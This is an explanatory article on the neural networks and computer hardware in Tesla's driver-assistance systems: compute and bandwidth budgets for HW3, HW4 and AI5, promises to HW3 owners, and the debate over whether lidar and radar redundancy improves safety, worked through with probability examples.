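The network mixes the regions' features in these proportions to fill in the map. At the cyclist's location, a well-trained network gives most of the weight to the regions that contain the wheel in one image and the rider in the other.

Tesla presented a system that used attention at its first AI Day. Tesla's earlier software had detected objects in each image separately and then merged the detections. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, said this worked badly for large vehicles when no single camera showed the whole vehicle. Tesla's software also warped every image to match a standard, imaginary camera, to correct for small differences in how the factory had mounted each car's cameras.

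### Occupied space and memory

A map of known objects leaves out anything the network has not learned to recognise. At the second AI Day, Tesla presented an occupancy network, which divides the space around the car into small blocks and estimates whether each contains something and how that thing is moving. The car can then steer around a mattress on the road without identifying it. This reduces the difficulty many single-camera methods have with unfamiliar objects, but the network still infers an object's shape and position from images, so it can miss one that blends into the road.

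Smaller blocks give a more detailed picture, but the computer has to handle many more of them. A volume 80 metres long, 80 metres wide and 8 metres high contains 800,000 blocks with sides of 40 centimetres. Halving the sides to 20 centimetres raises the number to 6.4 million.

The computer also needs a memory, because a cyclist who passes behind a parked van disappears from the latest images. Tesla's 2021 system stored features from earlier images in two queues. It added to one every 27 milliseconds, so that the network could keep track of a road user who had just gone out of sight. It added to the other each time the car had moved one metre. A car may wait at a red light for a minute after passing the arrows that mark its lane, and a queue based only on time would have discarded the arrows by then. Before using stored features, the software had to allow for the car's own movement, since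 a parked van 20 metres ahead is only 19 metres ahead after the car has driven one metre.

The last step was to choose a path. The planner generated many possible paths, predicted how other road users would respond and scored each path for safety, comfort and progress. To avoid the cyclist, the car's options might include stopping, slowing down to let the bicycle cross and steering behind it. Tesla said in 2021 that the planner could consider about 2,500 possibilities for a lane change in 1.5 milliseconds. A separate program then converted the best path into steering and acceleration.

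### One network from images to steering

A design with separate perception and planning steps loses information between them. The perception software might describe a cyclist as an object of a certain size, position and speed. If the rider is looking over one shoulder and about to turn, that description leaves out the detail that matters most for planning the car's path. Engineers can add a category for shoulder checks, but they cannot anticipate every useful detail.

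Tesla replaced most of this design with FSD v12, which it released widely in early 2024. According to the release notes, a single neural network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. Engineers call such a network end-to-end because it takes in images at one end and produces driving commands at the other. It still has to extract features, combine views and remember what has gone out of sight, but engineers no longer specify the form of the information passed between stages.

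In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, explained the choice in a long post on X. According to wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), Tesla regards separate modules for perception, prediction and planning as cumbersome and limiting. Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes the central technical point: "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". A gradient measures how much a small change in one weight would change the network's final error. For a weight in an early camera layer, training multiplies a chain of effects:

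effect of the weight on the error = effect of the weight on the features × effect of the features on the path × effect of the path on the error

Training can therefore adjust the early layers to improve the car's driving. Training a perception module separately might penalise a one-metre error in a parked car's position equally wherever that car is, whereas end-to-end training penalises the error more if it would cause a collision.

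Elluswamy also argued that some driving judgments are hard to write as rules. His example was a road with a large puddle, where the car must choose between driving through the water and briefly using the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on the size of the puddle, the view ahead and the traffic. A network can learn to make such choices from many examples of what good drivers did.

The post also describes how hard it is to train the network. Elluswamy counted the input as seven cameras with 5 megapixels each, 36 frames a second and 30 seconds of history, along with navigation, movement and sound. The video comes to about 38 billion pixels. Divided into patches of 5 by 5 pixels, it alone would make 1.5 billion pieces, and Elluswamy put the total at about 2 billion. The network must turn these into two outputs, the next steering command and acceleration. With so many inputs, it can easily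 learn a coincidence, such as braking for the brake lights of a car ahead even when that car is parked in another lane.

Such mistakes are harder to trace in an end-to-end network. In the older design, an engineer could check whether perception had missed a cyclist or the planner had chosen badly. Elluswamy answered that the network can also produce occupancy, lanes and written explanations for engineers to inspect. In FSD v15, the driving model itself generates the driver's display, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). These outputs help, but a correct display does not prove that the network used the same information to choose the path.

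The argument for end-to-end training also applies to cars that combine cameras with lidar and radar. Engineers could train a single network on data from all three, and the gradients would flow back through the layers that process each sensor's data.

### The computing budget for each pixel

Eight HW3 cameras with 1.2 megapixels each produce:

8 × 1.2 million × 36 = about 346 million pixels per second

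Eight 5-megapixel cameras would produce 1,440 million pixels a second. HW3 has two chips, each with a peak speed of about 72 trillion operations a second (72 TOPS). One chip can perform at most about 50,000 operations on each pixel from these cameras, or about 208,000 on each pixel from the lower-resolution ones. That limit covers everything the network does, including memory and planning.

It is smaller than it looks. Tesla's engineers wrote convolution as seven loops, one inside another. For each image, the chip goes through every output channel, every horizontal and vertical position, every input channel, and every row and column of the small grid of weights. Leaving out the loop over images, the cost is:

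operations = 2 × width × height × input channels × output channels × grid width × grid height

In a layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a 3 by 3 grid of weights, each weight needs one multiplication and one addition. The layer therefore needs 2 × 64 × 64 × 9, or about 74,000, operations at every position. With the small cameras, three such layers at full resolution would use all of one HW3 chip's computing capacity. With 5-megapixel cameras, even one would exceed that capacity.

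Networks avoid this by shrinking the image as they process it. If an early layer halves the width and height, each later layer has a quarter as many positions to process, so the same layer takes about 18,000 operations per original pixel. Shrinking also loses detail in small objects. A distant pedestrian 23 pixels tall spans about 12 positions after one halving, 6 after two and 3 after three. The network can store some of the lost detail in additional channels, but those also take computing time.

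The number of operations in a convolution is proportional to the image's width times its height, so an image with four times as many pixels needs four times as many operations if the network stays the same.

The computation needed for attention can grow faster than the number of pixels. If the network divides each HW3 image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, eight cameras produce 38,400 patches, and comparing every patch with every other takes about 1.5 billion comparisons. Moving from 1.2 to 5 megapixels per camera multiplies the number of patches by about 4.2 and the number of comparisons by about 17. Engineers can limit this growth by comparing only nearby patches, or by comparing the patches with a fixed number of places on the map. In the second case, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

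### Inside the HW3 chip

Tesla designed HW3 around multiplication and addition. In slides for the Hot Chips conference in August 2019, Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues at Tesla reported that these made up 99.7% of the operations in an example network. Each chip has ordinary processors, a small graphics processor and two accelerators that do little besides multiply and add.

Each accelerator contains a square array of 96 by 96 units, or 9,216 in all. A unit multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which counts as two operations. At two billion cycles a second, the peak speed is:

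9,216 × 2 × 2 billion = 36.9 trillion operations per second

Two accelerators give one chip 73.7 TOPS, which Tesla rounds down to 72, and the whole computer 144.

Supplying the array with numbers is almost as hard as multiplying them. If every unit fetched its own two numbers in every cycle, one accelerator would need about 37 terabytes of data a second. Tesla avoids this by sending each pixel value and each weight to 96 units. The array works on 96 image positions and 96 output channels at the same time, so it needs only 192 numbers for 9,216 multiplications.

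Each accelerator reads its numbers from 32 megabytes of internal memory. WikiChip's *Inside Tesla's Neural Processor In The FSD Chip* reports that an accelerator can read up to 384 bytes from this memory per cycle, or nearly 0.8 terabytes a second. According to Tesla's engineers, this keeps the array busy at least 80% of the time on most work. At 80%, about 167,000 operations are available per pixel with the small cameras, instead of 208,000.

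Low-precision arithmetic saves energy and memory. The accelerator multiplies 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values, and stores the sum of the products with more bits so that it does not overflow. Networks are usually trained with more precise numbers, which Tesla rounds before sending the network to cars. The rounding introduces small errors, but an 8-bit weight takes a quarter of the space of a 32-bit one. Adding two 32-bit integers also takes about one-ninth of the energy of adding two 32-bit numbers with decimal fractions, according to WikiChip's *FSD Chip*.

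Tesla had to limit HW3's power use because the computer had to fit into older cars with limited cooling. The engineers aimed for less than 100 watts, and the finished computer used 72. One chip uses 36 watts, including about 15 for its two accelerators.

HW3 had ample capacity in 2019. *Compute Solution for Tesla's Full Self Driving Computer* (Talpes, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2020) reports that it could process 2,300 frames a second, 21 times as many as its predecessor. Eight cameras at 36 frames a second deliver only 288. Tesla could therefore make its network about eight times as demanding as the one that figure was based on before HW3 could no longer keep up with the cameras. Over the following years, Tesla's networks grew far larger.

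HW3 also has a limit on image processing before the network runs. Each chip can accept 2.5 billion pixels a second from the cameras, but its image signal processor can handle only one billion. Eight 5-megapixel cameras would exceed the processor's limit by 44%, although Tesla's use of raw sensor readings avoids part of this processing.

### Memory bandwidth and delay

A chip with spare arithmetic capacity can still be too slow if it has to wait for data. An HW3 accelerator has 32 megabytes of fast internal memory, but one layer with 64 channels at the full resolution of a single HW3 camera produces 79 megabytes of 8-bit results. The computer must then process the image in pieces, shrink it or send results to its main memory, which is much slower. The same layer would produce 320 megabytes from a 5-megapixel image.

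If the network's weights do not fit on the chip, they also have to come from main memory, which can deliver at most 68 gigabytes per second, according to WikiChip. At 36 frames a second, that is 1.9 gigabytes per frame. A network with 2 billion 8-bit weights takes up 2 gigabytes, so the computer could not read every weight once between frames, even if the arithmetic took no time.

In April 2026, Musk named memory bandwidth as HW3's critical weakness, telling investors that HW3 had one-eighth as much as HW4, according to Stocktwits. 刘 (2026), in *数百万辆特斯拉HW3也可以用上FSD V14了，中国车型是否同步升级？*, gives the bandwidths as about 48 gigabytes a second for HW3 and 384 for HW4. WikiChip lists a higher maximum for HW3, which would give it between a fifth and a sixth of HW4's bandwidth. With either figure, the gap in bandwidth is larger than the gap in arithmetic speed, where HW4 is about 3.5 times as fast.

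Bandwidth matters most for autoregressive transformers, which use attention and produce their output one piece at a time. Dolphin Research's notes on the same call record Musk singling them out. Most chatbots write text this way. Elluswamy's *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote* (2023) included a section on generating lanes, and Tesla's network for this task also worked this way, describing a junction as a sequence of points and connections in which each new point depended on the previous ones.

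In convolution, the chip can read a weight once and use it at thousands of positions in the image. An autoregressive network has to read its weights again for each new piece of output. If it produces ten pieces per frame and fetches its weights from main memory each time, a bandwidth of 48 gigabytes a second limits it to about 130 million 8-bit weights, and 384 gigabytes a second limits it to about 1.1 billion. The multipliers may be idle for much of the time while the chip fetches weights.

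Delay also limits the design. Many computers process images more efficiently in batches, because each weight they fetch is then used for every image in the batch. But if HW3 collected eight successive frames from one camera, the first would be 194 milliseconds old before processing began, and a car at 30 metres per second would have travelled nearly 6 metres. Tesla therefore designed the chip to work efficiently on one image at a time.

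*The architectural implications of autonomous driving* (Lin et al., 2018) argued that a driverless car should respond to traffic within 100 milliseconds, and that its slowest responses matter more than its average. A car whose system usually takes 50 milliseconds but occasionally takes 500 would sometimes travel 15 metres at motorway speed before reacting. A planner that searches through possible paths may take longest in heavy traffic, when the car most needs a quick decision. A single network does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every frame, and Elluswamy listed predictable delay among its advantages in his 2025 post.

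### Two chips and the question of spare capacity

Musk rejected an engineer's proposal for a backup chip in 2015, but the later HW3 computer has two identical chips, each with its own memory, power supply and operating system. Both chips receive the images from every camera. Each power supply powers half of the cameras, so a failed supply does not disable all of them.

Each of the two chips works out its own plan for the car. A safety system compares the plans, and the car acts when they agree. In *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*, Cutress (2019) reports that when an audience member asked about disagreements, the speaker replied that the frame rate was high and that losing one frame did not affect performance. That answer is reasonable for a brief electrical fault, but a lasting disagreement would need a different response.

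This arrangement protects the car against a broken chip but gives little protection against a mistake by the network. If both chips run the same software on the same images and one fails to detect a pale truck against a bright sky, the other will too.

The backup also depends on each chip being able to work without the other. When another questioner at the same talk asked whether the chips shared the work, the speaker said Tesla had designed the pair mainly for safety, but the software team could use them "either way". If Tesla divides a large network between the two, it can run up to 416,000 operations on each pixel from the small cameras, but neither chip can then run the full network alone if the other fails.

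Tesla's computers are usually rated at 144 TOPS for HW3 and about 500 for HW4, counting both chips. Public sources do not establish whether the current software needs both. This matters more for a robotaxi than for a customer's car, because the customer is supposed to take over if the system fails. If one chip failed, a robotaxi could use a smaller network to pull over. That would be safe enough if the smaller network worked well, but it is a weaker safeguard than a second chip that can continue the journey normally.

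### HW4 and its unused pixels

For almost two years after HW4 reached customers, the software did not use the extra detail from the new, sharper cameras. HW4 cars at first ran software written for HW3, and the computer shrank their images to imitate the older cameras. A pedestrian who covered 53 pixels on the sensor covered only about 23 in the image the network received.

This saved Tesla from training and testing a second network, but early buyers of HW4 got better cameras without better long-range perception. Version 13.2.1 of FSD, released in December 2024, was the first to use the full resolution of all the cameras. In the release notes for v13, Tesla specified full-resolution video at 36 frames a second and reported that the delay between light reaching the camera and the car's response had halved.

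HW4 can perform fewer operations per pixel than HW3 because its pixel count grew faster than its computing power. With eight 5-megapixel cameras, its 500 TOPS provide about 347,000 operations per pixel, compared with 416,000 for HW3's two chips combined and its lower-resolution cameras. HW4 can still do more, because neighbouring pixels are often nearly alike and a good network does not have to process them all in equal detail. It can reduce the resolution of an empty road and keep more detail for the distance.

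At the annual shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said the driving software on HW4 (AI4) was about ten times as efficient as at the beginning of 2025, according to IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026). He had earlier said that v15 has about ten times as many parameters, mainly weights, as v14, yet it runs on the same computer. Musk credited better training, which can produce a network that gets more driving ability out of each operation. How well a car perceives the road therefore doesn't depend on hardware capacity alone. But such software improvements have limits, which HW3 owners have already reached.

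### What HW3 owners were promised and what they received

In April 2019, Musk introduced HW3 as the computer that would let Teslas drive without supervision. Many customers paid thousands of dollars for FSD on that understanding. Tesla had promised a free upgrade to HW3 to customers with older computers who bought FSD.

After HW4 arrived, Tesla released new software versions for it first. HW3 cars received v12.6.4 in February 2025 and then no major update for more than a year. In January 2025 Musk said Tesla would have to replace the computers of HW3 owners who had bought FSD. On the April 2026 earnings call, he said HW3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD". Dolphin Research also records him saying that Tesla had once believed HW3 would be capable of it. Tesla offered customers who had bought FSD a discount if they traded in their car for one with HW4, and it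 planned to offer upgrades as well, according to MarketBeat.

刘 reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that about 3.5 million cars had HW3 at that point. Replacing their computers would be a large undertaking and would not increase the resolution of their old cameras.

Tesla's other answer was v14 Lite, which it began sending to early testers on 29 June 2026. Engineers made it by distillation, training a much smaller network to imitate the decisions of the full v14 network that runs on HW4. The smaller network learns from the larger one's outputs as well as from recorded driving, so it can perform better than a network of the same size trained on recordings alone. It cannot copy everything the larger network does, because it has fewer weights and receives less detailed images.

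The update gave HW3 owners automatic parking and reversing, smoother braking and better choices at junctions. Model 3 and Model Y cars received it first, according to IT之家's *特斯拉确认：HW3版Model S/X即将迎来FSD V14 Lite* (2026). Older Model S and Model X cars with Intel processors did not get it until October, as Schock (2026) reported in *FSD v14 Lite erreicht erstmals das alte Tesla Model S/X*, and their version initially lacked the parking functions. In China, Tesla's customer service told 刘 in the summer that its driver assistance worked only with HW4.

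### AI4.1, AI5 and the changing plan for cars

Tesla is planning a modest revision of HW4. On the April call, Musk said that AI4.1, also called AI4+, would double each chip's memory from 16 to 32 gigabytes and increase both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth by about 10%. A forum post titled *Tesla Q1 Earnings* quotes him as expecting production in mid-2027. The extra memory would hold a larger network, but with so little added bandwidth, the chip could not read data from memory much faster.

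AI5 is a much bigger step. The figures below are peak speeds, and the first three rows count two chips.

| Computer | Peak speed | Memory per chip | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HW3 | 144 TOPS | up to 8 GB | In older cars, final major update probably delivered |
| HW4 (AI4) | about 500 TOPS | 16 GB | In current cars |
| AI4.1 | about 550 TOPS | 32 GB | Planned for 2027 |
| AI5 (one chip) | 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS | 72 GB | Volume production planned for the second quarter of 2027 |

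The AI5 speed and memory figures come from HardverFokusz.hu's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026), which reported in October that Tesla had reduced the planned memory. With eight 5-megapixel cameras, one AI5 chip at the top of that range could perform about 1.7 million operations per pixel, five times as many as HW4's two chips together.

Musk's plans for putting AI5 in cars have changed several times. He announced it in June 2024 as the next computer for Tesla's vehicles, and in January 2026 he said it would be the last one they needed. In April he reserved it for robots and data centres instead. He repeated this on 22 November, when someone on X asked when AI5 would arrive in new cars. Musk replied that it was going to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and that "Cars will remain at AI4," as Faisal (2026) reported in *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not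 Your Car*.

Less than two weeks later, at the shareholder meeting, Musk said that Tesla would gradually move its cars to AI5 in a few years, and perhaps later to AI6 and AI7. According to IT之家, his reason was the age of the manufacturing process used to make AI4. He also said he was very confident that AI4 could become ten times as safe as a human driver, and eventually a hundred times. He did not say whether owners of AI4 cars could upgrade.

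These statements are compatible if AI4 is good enough and Tesla simply expects to stop making an old chip. But Tesla was also confident that HW3 was enough, which is a reason for caution. Tesla cannot know how much computing unsupervised driving needs on all roads and in all weather until it has a system that can drive in those conditions.

### Power and range

When Musk announced AI5, he said it would draw up to 800 watts in complex surroundings. HW4 draws up to 160. The computer takes this power from the same battery as the motors, so it shortens the car's range:

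range = battery energy / (driving energy per kilometre + computer power / speed)

The range lost to the computer depends strongly on speed, because a slower car takes longer to cover each kilometre and the computer runs the whole time. The next table assumes a 75 kilowatt-hour battery and a car that uses 150 watt-hours per kilometre for everything except the computer. Without the computer, the car's range would be 500 kilometres.

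| Computer power | Range lost at 100 km/h | Range lost at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 72 watts (HW3) | 2 km | 8 km |
| 160 watts (HW4, maximum) | 5 km | 17 km |
| 800 watts (AI5, as announced in 2024) | 25 km | 75 km |

At a constant 800 watts, the computer would reduce range by 5% on a motorway and 15% in slow city traffic. The loss would matter most to robotaxis, which spend much of the day in cities and cannot earn money while recharging. A taxi running for 12 hours would use 9.6 kilowatt-hours on computing, about an eighth of this battery's capacity, and more energy to cool the computer.

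The 800-watt figure is probably too high for the chip Tesla now intends to build. At 2,500 TOPS, an 800-watt chip would deliver about 3 TOPS per watt, the same as HW4 at its maximum, even though AI5 uses a much newer manufacturing process. The figure may have referred to a computer with two chips or to an earlier design. *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips* (Lee, 2026) reports that Musk said in August 2026 that AI5 could do two to three times as much work per watt as Nvidia's products in cars and robots, at perhaps a tenth of the cost.

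### What lidar would save and what it would add

Cameras require more computation than lidar because the computer needs billions of operations to infer the distances that lidar measures. A lidar that returns a million points a second also produces far less data than eight cameras that return 346 million pixels. Most of the space around a car is empty, and lidar software can skip the empty parts. Gong and colleagues describe systems that sort the points into small blocks and apply convolution only where there is data to process.

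Adding lidar to a car with cameras saves computing only if the engineers use the lidar measurements to shrink the part of the camera network that estimates distance. If they keep the full camera network and add a second one for lidar, the car needs more computing. In both cases, the car still has to process camera images to read signs, see the colour of traffic lights and recognise a cyclist's hand signal.

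The software also has to align the lidar with the camera. An error of a tenth of a degree in the lidar's assumed direction shifts an object 100 metres away about 17 centimetres to one side of where the camera shows it. The sensors' clocks must also match, because a difference of 10 milliseconds shifts an object by 30 centimetres when the car is approaching it at 30 metres per second. Many lidars take about a tenth of a second to scan the whole scene. At that speed the car moves 3 metres during the scan, so the software must correct each point for the moment when the lidar measured it.

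Vibration, temperature and minor repairs can change the alignment between the lidar and cameras after the car leaves the factory, and the car has to detect and correct the change. Even with perfect alignment, the lidar may report an object where the camera network finds an empty road, and the computer needs a way to decide which result to use.

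## Whether a second kind of sensor adds safety or conflict

Most developers of driverless cars accept some disagreement between sensors because one sensor can detect what another misses. Musk argues that such disagreement makes the car more dangerous.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose a camera system misses a serious hazard once in 10,000 hours of driving, and a separate lidar and radar system does so equally often. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is:

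1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

Together they would miss a hazard about once in 100 million hours.

The difference matters for a large fleet. In March 2026 Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that its cars were covering more than 4 million driverless miles a week. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 4 million miles takes 200,000 hours. A fleet driving that much would have 20 such failures a week with one system, but about one every ten years with two independent systems.

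Even a small share of common-cause failures greatly reduces the benefit. If 1% of each system's failures have a cause that also makes the other fail, both fail together about once in a million hours, or once every five weeks across this fleet.

| Share of failures in common | Both systems fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million hours |
| 0.01% | 50 million hours |
| 1% | 1 million hours |
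| 10% | 100,000 hours |
| All | 10,000 hours |

Mobileye, Tesla's former supplier, has built a product on this reasoning. Its design, called True Redundancy, pairs a system that uses only cameras with one that uses only radar and lidar. Each builds its own picture of the surroundings and must be good enough to drive the car alone.

Mobileye argues that this also makes safety easier to prove. If a test produces no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about three divided by the number of hours driven. Directly showing a rate below one in 100 million hours would therefore take 300 million hours of driving, while showing a rate below one in 10,000 hours takes only 30,000 hours for each system.

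The shortcut works only if the two systems fail independently, which testing them separately cannot establish. To show that both fail together less than once in a million hours, Mobileye would need to run them together for about three million hours without a joint failure.

### How independent real failures are

Two systems can fail together even if neither affects the other, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose half of each system's failures happen in the same difficult 1% of driving hours. In those hours, each system fails once in 200 hours, and both fail together once in 40,000 hours. Averaged over all driving, that is about once in 4 million hours, 25 times the rate you would get by multiplying the two systems' overall failure rates.

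A different kind of sensor helps because it has trouble at different times from the camera. If the camera has trouble in hours with low sun and the lidar only in other hours, the same assumptions give a joint failure about once in 130 million hours.

Two sensors that rely on different physics can still fail together if engineers build the same limitation into both, as in Joshua Brown's fatal crash in 2016. According to NHTSA's *Investigation* (2017), Tesla's automatic emergency braking used both a camera and radar, but Tesla had designed both for collisions with the rear of another vehicle. The camera's software was trained to classify vehicles from images of their backs, and the radar was designed to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car. The truck in Brown's crash was crossing the road, with its side facing the camera.

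The limitation was common at the time. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none said its automatic braking was designed for crossing traffic. In the agency's track tests, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing target. NHTSA found no defect in the Tesla, because such systems could not handle that kind of crash. Adding a third sensor with the same design limit would not have helped Brown.

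Two perception systems can also share a computer, a power supply or a planner that makes a bad decision from correct data. If their networks were trained on the same drives, both may lack examples of the same rare object. The 1% in the calculation above is therefore only an illustration, and measuring the real figure requires long tests of the complete car.

### Braking on either report or only on both

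The simplest way to combine two sensors is to let each one's software decide whether there is an obstacle and then apply a rule. The car can brake if either system reports an obstacle, or only if both do.

Suppose each system misses 1 in 100 real obstacles and raises a false alarm at 1 in 1,000 harmless objects, such as signs and bridges. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
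|---|---|---|
| One system alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Brake if either reports an obstacle | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| Brake only if both report an obstacle | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A car that passes 100 harmless objects an hour would brake unnecessarily about once every five hours if it braked when either sensor reported an obstacle, and once in 10,000 hours if it braked only when both did. But the "both" rule misses 200 times as many real obstacles. The "either" rule is not automatically safer, because unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end crash.

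Tesla has tried both approaches. Its early emergency braking used the "both" rule. NHTSA did not blame this rule for Brown's death, and the "either" rule would not have stopped the car if neither system treated the truck as a target.

In September 2016 Tesla moved to letting radar trigger braking on its own. Its announcement, reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology*, described false alarms as the main problem. The concave end of a discarded drinks can could reflect enough radio energy to look like a large obstacle. An overhead sign beyond a rise in the road, or a bridge where the road dips, could appear to be directly in the car's path. By the time the car was close enough to tell whether it would pass underneath, it would be too late to brake.

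Older automotive radars were especially bad at telling a bridge from a stopped truck because they could hardly measure height. From a radar in the car's front bumper, the underside of a bridge 5 metres above the road and 150 metres away is less than 2 degrees above horizontal. The radar's speed measurement does not help either, since a bridge and a stopped truck both approach at the car's own speed.

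Tesla's solution was a whitelist, a map of harmless objects that cars should not brake for. At first, cars would take no action and only record where radar would have made them brake. If several drivers passed the same object safely, Tesla would add it to the list. Once the data showed that false alarms would be rare, cars would begin to brake gently on radar alone, and brake fully only when the system was about 99.99% certain of a collision. The whitelist reduces false alarms, but it could make a truck stalled under a listed bridge harder to detect.

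### Musk's and Karpathy's case against more sensors

In April 2021, shortly before Tesla dropped radar, Musk asked on Twitter, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He answered, in a passage quoted by InsideEVs, that vision was much more precise, so Tesla should concentrate on it instead of sensor fusion.

Musk extended the argument to lidar in August 2025. According to Teslarati, Uber's chief executive had said that all of Uber's self-driving partners combined cameras, radar and lidar, and that he thought this was the right solution but could be wrong. Musk replied on X that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention", and asked which sensor wins when they disagree. He added that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety and that contention was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving*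 (2025) quotes the post in full and points out that Waymo had already been testing driverless cars on freeways for years, with employees as passengers.

Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI, gave a talk about Tesla's decision to drop radar at a computer vision conference in June 2021. *Tesla Vision*, a set of notes on the talk, gives false braking at bridges and manhole covers as the main reason. It also describes radar losing track of a car ahead when that car braked hard, then detecting it again.

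Karpathy showed an example of a car approaching a stationary vehicle. The older system, which used cameras and radar, detected the vehicle at 110 metres, while the new camera-only system began slowing at 180 metres. A car travelling at 30 metres per second can stop within 110 metres on a dry road, but it needs more than that on a wet one, where 180 metres is enough. This is a real improvement, but the new system also had a much better neural network. Tesla would have had to test that network with radar as well to isolate radar's effect.

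The crash figures in the talk were too limited to settle the question. The notes give one crash per 5 million miles for the old system and no rate for the new one, which had driven 1.7 million miles on Autopilot. At the old rate, the expected number of crashes over that distance would be only about a third of one.

In October 2022, after leaving Tesla, Andrej Karpathy explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast how extra sensors complicate engineering and production. Each sensor needs suppliers, replacement parts and people to write its low-level software, and a shortage of one part can stop a production line. Manufacturers also change their sensors over time, so the training data ends up including several kinds of radar with different characteristics. He said that this adds "noise and entropy" to everything and distracts engineers from vision, which offers the most information.

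He said Tesla had compared its system with and without the extra sensors and that "the delta was not massive". He thought a large fleet for collecting data mattered much more than lidar, and he predicted that some other companies would drop lidar too. Waymo's sixth-generation system, introduced in 2026, still has cameras, lidar and radar.

Karpathy's argument is stronger than Musk's because it does not depend on extra information being harmful. Engineers who are fitting radar into the system have less time to improve the cameras' neural network. But the small benefit that Tesla measured came from its own radar and software, so it is weak evidence about modern lidar or high-resolution radar. Tesla also continued to find other sensors useful outside customers' cars. According to *Tesla Vision*, Tesla's offline process for labelling training videos could combine camera data with radar and lidar.

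### Why disagreement need not make a car less safe

Software does not have to choose a winner when two sensors disagree. It can give each measurement a weight according to its usual error:

weight = 1 / error²

Suppose a camera system estimates that a car is 100 metres away, with a typical error of 4 metres, and another sensor estimates 95 metres, with a typical error of 3 metres. The weighted average is 96.8 metres. If the errors are independent and neither sensor has a consistent bias, the typical error of that average is 2.4 metres, smaller than either sensor's error.

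The same principle applies to whether an obstacle exists at all. For each sensor, engineers can estimate how much more likely its current reading is if there is an obstacle than if the road is clear. They multiply these ratios by the odds beforehand:

odds of an obstacle = odds beforehand × camera ratio × radar ratio

Suppose the odds of an obstacle ahead are 1 to 10,000 before any sensor reading, and a good radar returns an echo that is 950 times as likely with an obstacle as without one. On a clear day, the camera system detects nothing. It would miss only 2% of real obstacles and almost always detects nothing on an empty road, so the likelihood ratio of detecting nothing is about 0.02. The odds of an obstacle are then about 1 to 530. In fog, the camera system would miss most obstacles, so the ratio might be 0.9, and the odds rise to about 1 to 12.

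If hitting an obstacle is 50 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the odds of an obstacle are better than 1 to 50. It should therefore drive on in clear weather and brake in fog, even though the sensors disagree in the same way in both cases. Neither sensor should always override the other, because the right weight for each depends on the conditions.

A general result in decision theory is that extra information, if weighted correctly, cannot make the best available decision worse on average, because the decision-maker can always ignore it.

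However, the weights have to be right. Under a bridge, an old radar returns a strong echo whether or not there is an obstacle, so its true ratio is close to 1. Suppose the software still uses 950, and a shadow makes the camera system's result inconclusive. The software calculates the odds of an obstacle as about 1 to 11 and brakes, although the true odds are 1 to 10,000. With the correct ratio, it would ignore the radar and do as well as a camera-only car.

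Musk's argument is therefore sound for a car whose software relies too heavily on a poor sensor, and it can also be sound for a company that lacks the time or computing power to combine the data properly. It does not show that lidar or radar reduces safety in general. Musk made an exception in 2021 for high-resolution radar, which he said did not exist. Electrek sent him examples, but he did not reply. Waymo's cars had six such radars by 2025.

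In an interview described in Brad Ideas' *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors*, Zoox co-founder Jesse Levinson agreed with Karpathy that more sensors mean more work and more noise, but said that a team that fuses the data well can handle contradictions. Brad Templeton, who wrote the article, added that a system that does not yet work is not simpler than a complicated one that does. That was a strong point in 2022, when Tesla had no driverless service, but it is weaker now that Tesla has one.

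Mobileye has proposed another way to settle disagreements, using three systems. A primary system proposes a path and a guardian system checks it. If the guardian rejects the path, the car follows a fallback system's path. At least two of the three must fail before the car takes a dangerous path. If each fails independently once in 10,000 hours, at least two fail together about once in 33 million hours.

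### Waymo's single view from three sensors

Waymo combines its sensors' data earlier, without first making a separate estimate from each sensor. In a summer 2026 talk at Startup School, an event run by the investment firm Y Combinator, Dolgov said the sensors are "not backups to each other", according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). A network called an encoder extracts features from each sensor's data, and the rest of the system combines these features into one view. Dolgov had told Cheeky Pint in March that Waymo does not make separate estimates from each sensor and compare them, or switch from one sensor to another.

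This approach can use evidence too weak to count as a detection from any one sensor. Dolgov described a Waymo car passing a stopped bus in San Francisco. The car detected a pedestrian behind the bus, slowed and moved over before the person came into view. Engineers later found that lidar pulses had passed under the bus and reflected faintly off the pedestrian's moving feet. With an "either" or "both" rule, the lidar software would probably have discarded such a noisy signal before the sensors' results were compared.

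The joint view makes the sensors less independent than Mobileye wants, because a mistake in the shared part of the network can affect how the car uses all three, even though they work on different physical principles. Waymo partly compensates by also representing objects, roads and signs explicitly, which Dolgov said lets it run additional safety checks while the car is driving.

Waymo's sensors can also serve as backups. Dolgov showed a car that had caught a tree branch its wipers could not remove. The car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Engineers must train a joint network for such cases, or it may misread a blocked sensor as an empty road.

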